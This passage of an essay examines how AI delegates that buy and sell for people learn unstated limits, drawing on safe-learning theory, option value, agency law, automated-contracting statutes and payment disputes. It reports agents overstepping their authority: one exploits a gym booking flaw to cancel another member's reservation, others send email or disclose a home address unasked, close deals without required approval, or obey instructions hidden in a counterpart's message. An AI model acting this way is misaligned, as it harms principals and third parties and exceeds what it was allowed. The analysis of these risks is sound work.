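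Damage to a principal's reputation may be temporary. Resy, a restaurant booking service, temporarily suspended one man's account after Instinct flooded it with reservation attempts. Counterparts can also ban delegates altogether. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers. A customer can't become exempt from such a ban by apologizing for his own agent.

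A violation can damage a relationship even if it does no other harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an innocuous email from her account without checking with her. She said this broke her trust.

Sometimes a delegate harms someone other than its principal. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes an agent that exploited a security flaw and cancelled another member's reservation to move its owner up the waitlist. An owner who benefits this way may not want to object, and the delegate won't learn from the other member's complaint unless somebody passes it on.

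Whether a harm lasts can also depend on when the principal finds out. With a prompt report, Robb could have called off Usman's visit but could not have taken back the address.

### What it costs to learn from violations

In an invented example, a principal has 40 unstated limits, and in each deal the delegate has a 0.02 chance of crossing any given limit it has not yet learned. Over 50 deals, the chance that it crosses a given limit at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64, so on average it crosses about 25.4 of the 40. If one violation in ten does $500 of lasting harm, the expected loss is 25.4 × 0.1 × $500, or about $1,270.

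| How the delegate learns | Expected violations in 50 deals | Expected lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| It never learns | 40 | $2,000 |
| An immediate objection teaches it one limit | 25 | $1,270 |
| The same objection arrives five deals later | 28 | $1,390 |
| The objection arrives five deals later, and until then the delegate repeats the act in half its deals | 87 | $4,340 |
| An immediate objection correctly teaches it four related limits | 10 | $500 |

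Even if the delegate learns perfectly from immediate objections, it avoids only 15 of the 40 violations. An objection comes too late to prevent the first violation of a limit, and the delegate crosses each limit so rarely that most violations are first ones. After 50 deals, it still hasn't discovered about 15 of the limits. The principal has only about a 7 percent chance of getting through all 50 deals without lasting harm.

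A late objection does little damage if the delegate seldom repeats the act. But delegates often do the same thing many times, as when a reply template that contains an address goes to every buyer who asks about pickup. The fourth row shows what happens when a delegate keeps repeating an act until the principal notices. In that case, promptly telling the principal what the delegate has done helps more than any improvement in how the delegate learns from his objection.

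The last row shows how far generalization can reduce violations. If an objection about the address also teaches the delegate not to give out the seller's phone number, his workplace or the hours when he is home, it learns three limits without crossing them. This depends on the delegate grouping the limits correctly, though, and the experiments on current models give little reason to assume it will. Grouping them too broadly would also lose the principal sales, which the table leaves out.

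The example's least realistic assumption is that every lasting harm amounts to a $500 loss. A delegate may do a hundred trivial, irreversible things and then tell the wrong person where its principal lives. An average loss of $25 a deal is a poor measure of the risk of such a serious harm.

### Asking before acting

A delegate can also learn a limit by asking before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can learn safely this way. The paper defines "catastrophe" as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle, so a leaked address also counts.

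In their model, the agent faces a series of *T* situations. In each one it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do there. The payoff *μ* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that situation, assuming that none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through the whole series is the product of its payoffs:

*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T

Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, so an agent can make up for a bad result with good ones later. It can't do this when payoffs are multiplied. An agent that is 99 percent safe in each of 50 deals has a high average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 0.61.

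The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret here means the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks the mentor to approach 0 as *T* grows.

To apply an answer to new situations, the agent needs some link between them. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's choice in situation *x*. The model assumes that

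|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

for some fixed number *L*. If the agent uses in *x* what the mentor advised in *x*′, the loss of safety is therefore at most proportional to how different the two situations are. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. A seller's answer about one stranger would be a good guide to a similar stranger and a poor guide to a courier.

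Even with this assumption, in the general case the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if it asks in a shrinking share of situations. This means that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk, and an answer about one section gives the agent no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no answer for most sections, so it has to guess in those.

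For example, let *L* be 1 and suppose that an agent meets a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It will guess in at least 900,000 situations, and about half of those guesses will be wrong. A wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of having avoided one is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor chooses by a rule from a known family, and that this family is simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes are harmless. Formally, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of choices the rules can fit. Under these assumptions, regret and the rate of asking can both approach 0.

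The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to check these rules. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. The weighting limits the number of mistakes. The distance check keeps each mistake small because the algorithm acts without asking only in situations close to one where the mentor chose the same action.

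### Irreversible moves and the number of questions

A delegate has to close deals as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward, in settings where an action can permanently change what is possible afterwards and nobody resets the agent.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent has no information about which is which. Some earlier theories would count an agent that ends up in Hell as successful if it gets as much reward as it can there. The 2025 paper compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and may have gone to Heaven, so the agent's first choice counts in the evaluation.

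Under much the same assumptions as before, the agent's average shortfall in reward approaches 0, and so does its rate of asking. The proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that reflect where each action is likely to lead. The guarantee then implies that the agent ends up in much the same situations as the mentor, and so gets nearly as much reward.

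A delegate might have to keep asking questions often, because the bound on their frequency falls slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total number of questions over *T* deals grows in proportion to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). With *n* = 5, and ignoring constant factors, that allows about 36 questions in the first 50 deals and 560 in the first 1,000. A delegate might need fewer, since the bound covers the worst case, but a sale takes more than five numbers to describe, which raises the bound. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and current models misjudge this when they apply a lesson too widely.

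### When the principal speaks only afterwards

Both results depend on the mentor answering before the agent acts. In the two catastrophe models, the agent follows the mentor's advice in any unfamiliar situation. In standard learning theory, the agent chooses first and then learns what the right choice was, which does no harm when the agent can recover from any mistake.

A principal who objects only after the agent has acted is a mentor in the standard order. Even an accurate objection to an irreversible violation comes too late to help with that case. An agent that learns in Hell which action led there can't use the information. Local generalization limits the damage only near situations the mentor has already judged, so it doesn't help with the first case of a new kind.

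Suppose, again for illustration, that a delegate will face 20 unfamiliar kinds of decision, and that the choice it judges best in each has a 5 percent chance of causing irreparable harm. If its principal objects only after it acts, its chance of avoiding such harm in all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, however clear the objections are. If it can ask him before acting and he always answers correctly, the chance is 1.

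Objections to smaller, reversible violations could still teach a delegate to avoid irreversible ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. They say their model doesn't capture this kind of learning, so their theorems offer no guarantee for a delegate that relies on it.

The theorems also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, whereas a real principal's answer can depend on how the delegate words the question.

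### Keeping options open

Economists have studied when it is better to delay an irreversible step. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an irreversible activity to some extent.

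Fisher (1997) restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* with two periods and a tract of land. Developing the land now settles its use for good, while preserving it now leaves both choices open later. Let *B*(0) and *B*(1) be the later benefits of having preserved or developed land, which nobody knows yet. A planner who will learn these benefits before choosing can expect E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}] from the second period. A planner who commits now on the basis of averages can expect only max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]}. The option value is the difference:

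E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}] − max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]}

It is never negative, because choosing after learning which option is better can't be worse on average than choosing beforehand. This holds even if the planner isn't especially afraid of losses.

A delegate faces the same choice when a buyer asks for the seller's address. Suppose that sending it is worth $20 if the seller doesn't mind and causes $100 of harm if he does, and that the chance he minds is 0.1. Sending the address at once has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100 = $8, and refusing has a value of 0, so a delegate that compared only these two would send it. If the delegate can ask the seller first, it will send the address only when he agrees, which has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 = $18. The option value is the $10 difference between asking and sending at once. Even if half of all buyers lost patience and left while the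 delegate waited, asking would be worth $9, which is still more than sending at once.

The conclusion would also hold if the harm were set at $1,000 instead of $100, or had no upper limit. The delegate would never send the address without an answer, and asking would still be worth $18 more than refusing outright.

Waiting helps only if it can bring the missing information, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. If a seller is asleep and the delegate waits for his answer until the buyer leaves, the delegate loses the sale and learns nothing.

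Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered and waiting may allow irreversible warming. A delegate trying to buy the last two seats on a flight has a similar problem, since it could buy seats its principal doesn't want or lose seats he does want. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

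### Remedies before the act

The delegate can ask before any step it couldn't reverse, even if it doesn't know the principal's unstated limits. Those limits differ from person to person, but nobody can recall a sent email, so a developer can list many irreversible steps in advance. The software should also enforce the list, because a model won't ask first if it fails to predict that its action will cancel something. The assistant that cancelled a flight was reportedly trying to display the cancellation terms. Code that held every cancellation for the principal's confirmation would have caught the mistake.

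A delegate can negotiate without committing the principal by making offers subject to approval. For example, it can tell a buyer, "I can do $65 if the seller confirms," and ask the seller once the terms are clear. This prevents a binding commitment but not a disclosure, because the buyer still knows whatever the delegate told him during the negotiation.

A delay gives the principal a chance to step in. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) suggest a "veto window", in which the agent shows a proposed trade with its reasons and then goes ahead unless the user stops it. They haven't tested this, and they warn that users who feel they must check every action will lose the benefit of delegating. A veto window suits steps that the delegate can reverse. If a message would disclose an address, the delegate should send it only after the principal approves, because the disclosure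 can't be undone.

Staged disclosure limits how much a single violation can reveal. The delegate can first tell an interested buyer only the neighborhood, then name the street once they have agreed on a price and time. It can send the building number after the seller approves the visit, or propose meeting at a café so that the buyer doesn't need the address. Each stage requires another message, and some buyers will find the vagueness suspicious.

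The delegate can often also pay to keep an action reversible. If there is a 10 percent chance that the principal will reject a $400 flight, a nonrefundable ticket has an expected loss of $40, so it is worth paying $30 more for a refundable one.

The principal can let the delegate practice on cheap deals first. In the example with 40 limits, 10 practice deals would reveal about 7 of them. Over the next 50 real deals, the delegate would then cross about 21 limits instead of 25, and the expected loss would fall from $1,270 to about $1,040. That is a modest gain for 10 practice deals, and it depends on those deals doing no lasting harm themselves.

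A low price doesn't guarantee that. Robb's keyboard was cheap, but Muse sent his real address. A safer exercise would use friends as buyers and a made-up address, and the principal would read the whole conversation afterwards. He should object to anything he dislikes, but finding nothing wrong shouldn't count as general permission, because the delegate could carry that permission over to high-stakes deals, as some agents did in *The Memory Trap*.

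### How needing approval affects bargaining

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by being visibly unable to give way. If an agent can't change its instructions, and the other side knows this, the other side has to accept the terms in those instructions or lose the deal. Schelling's examples include a government whose legislature has fixed its position by law. Its negotiators can hold firm more convincingly than negotiators who are free to accept the best deal they can get.

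Suppose a seller would accept anything above $50 and a buyer would pay up to $80. A delegate free to accept $55 may do so. If the buyer can see that the delegate can't go below $70, he will do better to pay $70 than to walk away. Software can enforce this limit, because persuasion has no effect on a price check written in ordinary code. The risk is that the seller loses a sale to another buyer who would pay only $65, a price that would have suited them both.

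Needing approval doesn't help if the buyer expects the seller to approve anything reasonable, because the buyer has no reason to improve his offer when the delegate has to check. He may even offer less at first, in case the seller comes back asking for more, or prefer another seller who can agree immediately. The delegate must not invent an approval requirement to gain time, since that would be lying to the buyer.

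A delegate can avoid much of this by settling the price separately from the irreversible step of sharing the seller's address. If the seller has authorized a price range, the delegate can commit to $70 at once and say that it will send the pickup address when the seller confirms the visit. The buyer then knows the price is settled, and the seller still decides who gets his address.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what people give up by keeping control in a negotiation. In groups of three, 243 people traded colored chips that had a different private value for each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An "Advisor" proposed a move that the player could change, a "Coach" commented on the player's own move, and a "Delegate" moved for the player, who could not veto the move. Players could also move without the help.

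In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 54 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the Advisor by 0.6, and the Coach by 2.6. Only the Delegate's increase was statistically significant, and it did not remain so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10).

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people diluting the AI's proposals. Players changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from the Advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. But accepted AI-assisted offers created almost as much value per trade in Advisor games as in Delegate games (3.20 against 3.29). The gap was larger for offers people made on their own (2.68 against 3.11), which suggests that the human veto explains only part of the result. Players also had only 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took about 10 seconds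 to respond, which left less time to review its advice.

The chip game also had no violations for human review to prevent. The researchers assigned every chip a value, and no player could leak an address or offend a friend. The experiment can therefore show the trades lost because of review, but not the violations that review would prevent.

### Whether asking defeats the purpose

A principal who has to approve everything gains little by delegating the selling, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. But the delegate doesn't have to ask about everything, because relatively few steps do lasting harm. In the example with 40 limits, about 25 violations occur in 50 deals, and only 2.5 of them do lasting harm. Suppose that the delegate can't tell which acts cross a limit, and that five out of every six acts it asks about cross none. It then needs about 150 questions,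 or three per deal, if it asks about every kind of doubtful act, but only about 15 if it asks just about irreversible steps. If the principal reads those 15 questions and the delegate recognizes the steps that can do lasting harm, they prevent an expected loss of $1,270, or about $83 per question.

The delegate would still commit the other 23 or so violations and learn from the principal's objections to them. It can also combine several points in one question, so that it interrupts the principal only once. Before Usman's visit, Muse could have asked Robb, "He offers this price and wants to come tonight at nine. Shall I accept and send him your home address?"

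Being asked may also bother people less than the objection assumes. After trying all three kinds of help, 44 percent of participants in Zhu and colleagues' study said they would choose the Advisor again, and 19 percent chose the Delegate. But they were playing a game that held their attention, and someone who hands over a sale to get on with other work may feel differently.

The impossibility result covers principals whose answers follow no pattern simple enough to learn. A delegate working for such a person has to keep asking or risk a violation that can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it. A seller who thinks the delegate asks about his address too often can handle that step himself and delegate the rest of the sale.

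## What an objection can undo in law and in payments

A principal who objects to a deal often wants to get out of it, as well as to stop the delegate from making another like it. Whether he can get out depends mostly on what the delegate was allowed to do, or appeared to be allowed to do, and much less on how strongly he objects.

### Actual and apparent authority

In agency law, an agent is a person, such as a broker, who acts for a principal and can bind the principal to a deal. The best-known American summary of this law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which strongly influences courts although it is not a statute. Lawyers disagree about whether software can be an agent in this sense, so this section begins with the simpler case of a human agent.

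A human agent has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. The principal's unexpressed wishes don't count. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of Henry II of England, who exclaimed in frustration that somebody should rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons took him at his word and killed Becket. Henry later protested that he had never intended it, but on Kleinberger's analysis the barons were still his agents, because they had interpreted his words reasonably.

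A principal who gives an agent wide discretion is bound by whatever the agent reasonably does with it, even if he later regrets granting it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have charged $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, since the boss set a deadline but no budget.

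A side constraint that the principal never mentioned may therefore have no effect on the deal. The delegate violates the constraint if the principal would have refused when asked, but actual authority depends on whether a sensible agent would have known that the principal would refuse. So a sale at half price can violate the constraint and still be fully authorized.

A sale may bind the principal even if the agent broke a limit the principal had stated. Suppose a seller privately tells his agent not to go below $70 and tells buyers to deal with the agent, who then sells for $60. The agent had no actual authority to sell at that price. But the buyer reasonably believed he did, because the seller had sent buyers to him. The agent therefore had apparent authority, and the sale binds the seller. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls apparent authority "ostensible authority", the usual term in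 Commonwealth countries.

The Restatement has a similar rule for buyers who don't know that an agent is involved. The principal can't rely on private instructions that such a buyer would have had no reason to expect. Usman was in roughly this position, since he thought he was writing to Robb himself. But Robb lives in Canada, where a court would treat the American rules as guidance at most.

These rules protect only reasonable buyers. Someone offered a $2,000 camera for $20 should suspect a mistake. An agent also doesn't gain apparent authority just by saying he can accept any price, because the buyer's belief has to come from something the seller said or did.

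Delegates may often act without actual authority. In Liu's tests, 17 open-weight models made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. A real buyer usually wouldn't know the approval was missing.

A principal can protect himself by telling buyers the limits of his agent's authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that would let a counterpart check when and under what conditions an AI agent may act, which would make it harder to rely on apparent authority. A line in the listing, such as "The seller confirms all pickups himself," would have some of the same effect. Disclosure suits pickups better than prices, because a seller who publishes a floor of $70 will get offers of $70.

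The principal also has to tell both his agent and the agent's buyers that he objects. If he withdraws a permission, the agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice, but apparent authority lasts as long as a buyer can reasonably believe the agent still has permission. Suppose a seller tells only his agent, "No more discounts." If the agent gives another discount to a regular buyer who hasn't heard this, the seller may still have to honor it.

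### Approving a deal afterwards

If the agent had neither kind of authority, the deal doesn't bind the principal, but he can approve it afterwards. This approval, called ratification, has the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, compares it to an option, since the principal can see how prices have moved before he decides. Much of the law on ratification limits how far he can use that advantage against the other party.

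To ratify an agent's act, the principal must know all the material facts and make clear what he is approving. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which an attorney settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for clients. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that he hadn't clearly done so, because he had signed nothing for the fund stating that he ratified it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of the relevant events.

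A seller who writes "Thanks, great price!" without knowing that his agent also promised free delivery has therefore probably not ratified the deal. But he can't protect himself by refusing to check what the agent promised. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about illegal text-message advertising in which the court found no ratification by a company that didn't know about the violation and had no reason to investigate. A seller who has already caught his agent promising free delivery has such a reason.

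According to DeMott, silence alone doesn't ratify a deal, even if the principal knows everything about it. Silence can count as approval when past dealings give him reason to know that the other party will take it that way. A court may also stop him from denying that he approved if he created an appearance of approval and the other party relied on it.

Keeping the benefit of a deal is stronger evidence. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation that someone else took on for him if he knows about it and accepts its benefit. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal had received and resold property that his agent bought without authority. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that this didn't amount to ratification if he learned the truth only after the sale, when he could no longer give the property back. A principal who reads his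 delegate's report and then keeps the goods can't make that argument.

Countries treat a principal's long silence differently. In Germany, DeMott reports, the other party can demand an answer, and if the principal says nothing for two weeks, the law treats the silence as a refusal. In Belgium, a long silence counts as approval. Both rules end the other party's uncertainty.

Many principals will be surprised that they can't ratify an unauthorized deal while rejecting one of its terms. Say an agent without authority sells the principal's keyboard for $60 and promises free delivery. The principal likes the price but objects to the delivery. He can't ratify the price alone, because the buyer never agreed to pay $60 and collect the keyboard himself. The principal can accept the whole deal, reject it, or ask the buyer to agree to a change. Most of the legal systems that DeMott compares follow this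 rule, although Dutch law may require the other party to accept a partial ratification if that would reduce his loss.

A seller who ratifies a deal also takes on responsibility for how the agent got it. If the buyer agreed to $60 because the agent falsely said that the keyboard was new, the seller can't keep the money and deny responsibility for the lie.

The seller has to decide fairly soon. In the United States, the buyer may withdraw before the seller ratifies, but in England he can't. The seller also can't ratify once events have made it unfair to bind the buyer. An American seller who likes most of the deal but spends a week objecting to the rest could lose the sale. But if the agent had apparent authority, the sale already binds both sides, and the seller's objection to the delivery is only a request to change it.

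A delegate shouldn't take ratification as a sign that its principal didn't mind. He may have kept the $60 because finding another buyer was too much trouble. His approval covers that sale and doesn't authorize the delegate to make another like it. But DeMott points out that if a principal knows about similar acts and repeatedly lets them pass, this can be evidence of actual authority for the next one and can also create apparent authority. A seller who keeps a deal he dislikes should therefore say that it was an exception, and the delegate should record both that he accepted this sale and that it must ask before promising delivery again.

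### Whether software can be an agent

A comment in the Restatement states that, at present, a computer program can't be an agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the words "at present" allow for a different rule later, and that the comment cites a single article in support. Kleinberger agrees with the Restatement and calls "electronic agent", a phrase in a model statute on computer information, oxymoronic.

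Kolt lists scholars on both sides of the debate over applying agency law to AI. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law fits current AI well because it already provides for agents who use their own discretion and sometimes act against instructions. Shawn Bayern argues that it needlessly complicates the question of who answers for an algorithm's unexpected acts. Kolt also mentions a compromise view, that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

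*AI Agents are not ready* objects on more practical grounds that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The paper also argues that AI agents can't meet an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability can't deter them. Desai and Riedl start from similar facts but would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent through training and technical restrictions on what the software can do.

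Treating a delegate as a legal agent would give its user a defense. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape a deal typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. If the software is only a tool, neither argument works, because the user made the deal himself and a tool has no authority to exceed. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman's worry that agency law would release users just when their systems become most autonomous. A buyer can usually pursue a human agent who sold something without authority, but he can't collect damages from a program.

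### Contracts made by software

Legislators have addressed part of this problem without settling whether software is an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The act's official comments, however, describe such a program as a tool and make its user responsible for the results.

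Under UETA, someone who makes an error while dealing with the other side's automated system, such as typing 100 for 10 in an online store, can cancel the order if the system gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error. He must also notify the store promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. This rule probably doesn't help when his own delegate orders 100, because it refers to an error made by the individual. The ordinary law of mistake would then apply, and it rarely releases someone from his own mistake unless, for example, the other side had reason to know of it.

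The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, deals with unexpected acts more directly. It is a template that has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. According to the official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), attribution doesn't depend on the user's state of mind, and the user need not have known about the system's individual steps.

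A separate, optional article offers a way out. The other party can't rely on an act if two conditions hold:

- The user couldn't reasonably have expected the act.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The drafters had in mind acts so surprising that the user would have refused the contract or agreed only on fundamentally different terms. Suppose a delegate accepts $30 for a keyboard listed at $60. The seller might meet the first condition, but people often sell used keyboards cheaply, so a buyer could honestly think he had found a bargain, though that would be harder to claim at $1.

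The second condition would also apply to a buyer who tricks the delegate. A buyer who hides the instruction "accept this offer now" in a message can hardly claim that he thought the seller expected the result. In Liu's tests, models followed an instruction hidden in the counterpart's message in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained one.

The optional article would do little for a principal with an unusual private limit. If his delegate agrees to an ordinary pickup at an ordinary price, the buyer can't tell from the deal that anything is wrong. Apparent authority leaves the same gap, also because the buyer can't respect a limit he can't see.

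The Model Law also leaves open any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system. The European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legislation, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Its reporters have since drafted contract terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). The institute had not approved these terms as of May 2026.

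### Getting the money back

A consumer whose delegate buys the wrong thing will probably dispute the charge with his bank first. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a US cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The journalist whose agent bought $31 eggs had connected it to his card and received the eggs.

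Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, produces much the same result for different reasons. If an account holder gives someone his card or login, he is liable for that person's transfers, even if they exceed what he allowed, until he tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. That rule was written for relatives and colleagues, and if a bank instead treats an AI delegate as a tool, the account holder made the transfer himself. Either way, a payment isn't unauthorized just because he had told the delegate not to make it.

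Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, reports that banks treat an authorized agent's purchases as the user's responsibility. It names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. The article relies on one executive, Aaron Painter, whose company sells identity checks, so cardholders should check their card's terms to confirm the protection.

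| Route | Does it cover a mistaken purchase by an authorized delegate? | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card dispute | Usually not as unauthorized use, though the buyer can dispute goods that he never accepted or received | In writing, within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge |
| US debit card or bank transfer dispute | Usually not, unless he had already told the bank to stop the delegate's payments | Within 60 days of the statement |
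| Chargeback under a card network's rules | Only on listed grounds, such as goods that never arrived or weren't as described | Often within 120 days |
| Store's return policy | Yes, if the store accepts returns from people who change their minds | The store decides |
| EU right of withdrawal | Yes, for most goods bought online from a business | Within 14 days of delivery |

In a chargeback, the buyer's bank reverses a card payment and takes the money back from the merchant's bank. A store that delivered exactly what the delegate ordered has good grounds to contest the chargeback. The buyer then depends on the store's return policy, because US federal law gives no general right to return goods bought online. The federal three-day cooling-off rule covers sales in places such as the buyer's home, not online purchases.

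The EU right of withdrawal suits an objection much better. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, the buyer doesn't have to give a reason, so it makes no difference whether the delegate had authority or who made the mistake. The buyer usually has to return the goods within 14 days of withdrawing and may have to pay the postage. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to let buyers withdraw easily on the site or app where they made the contract.

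The right has gaps where delegates are likely to make mistakes. It doesn't cover passenger transport, hotel and restaurant bookings for a particular date, or perishable food, which probably includes the eggs. It also applies only when a consumer buys from a business, so neither the seller nor the buyer could use it in a private sale of a used keyboard.

The company that provides the delegate might owe its user something if a court treated the company as his agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* warns companies offering agents for transactions that this would bring a duty to act in the user's best interests. A provider may deny in its terms that it is anyone's agent, but Kleinberger explains that courts look at the actual relationship and treat such a denial as evidence at most. The user would have to make this argument in a lawsuit, and few people would sue over a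 keyboard. Robb expects a clearer permission prompt from Meta, but it would not compensate the user for a mistake already made.

### Objecting in time

A principal can teach his delegate a limit at any time, but several of these remedies expire. An unauthorized deal gets harder to reject once he knows about it and keeps the money. The UETA rule on errors requires prompt notice, and the EU period can end before a monthly card statement arrives. If the delegate reports a purchase the same day, the principal keeps remedies he could lose by finding out later.

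Complaining to the delegate doesn't use any of these remedies. "You paid how much?!" may change the next purchase, but neither the store nor the bank has heard it. When the principal objects to a deal, the delegate should ask, "Do you want to cancel this one, or keep it and have me do it differently next time?" If he wants to cancel, the delegate can draft a message to the counterpart rejecting the whole deal and, if he has grounds, a written dispute for the bank. It should also save the conversation and the receipt, and tell him the deadline. It shouldn't cancel anything on its own, since he may only be venting about a purchase he means to keep.

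A refund doesn't undo a disclosure or a bad rating, so the delegate needs to remember what it learned from the objection even after the money is returned. Robb couldn't have used any of these remedies, because Usman left without the keyboard and there was no payment to reverse.
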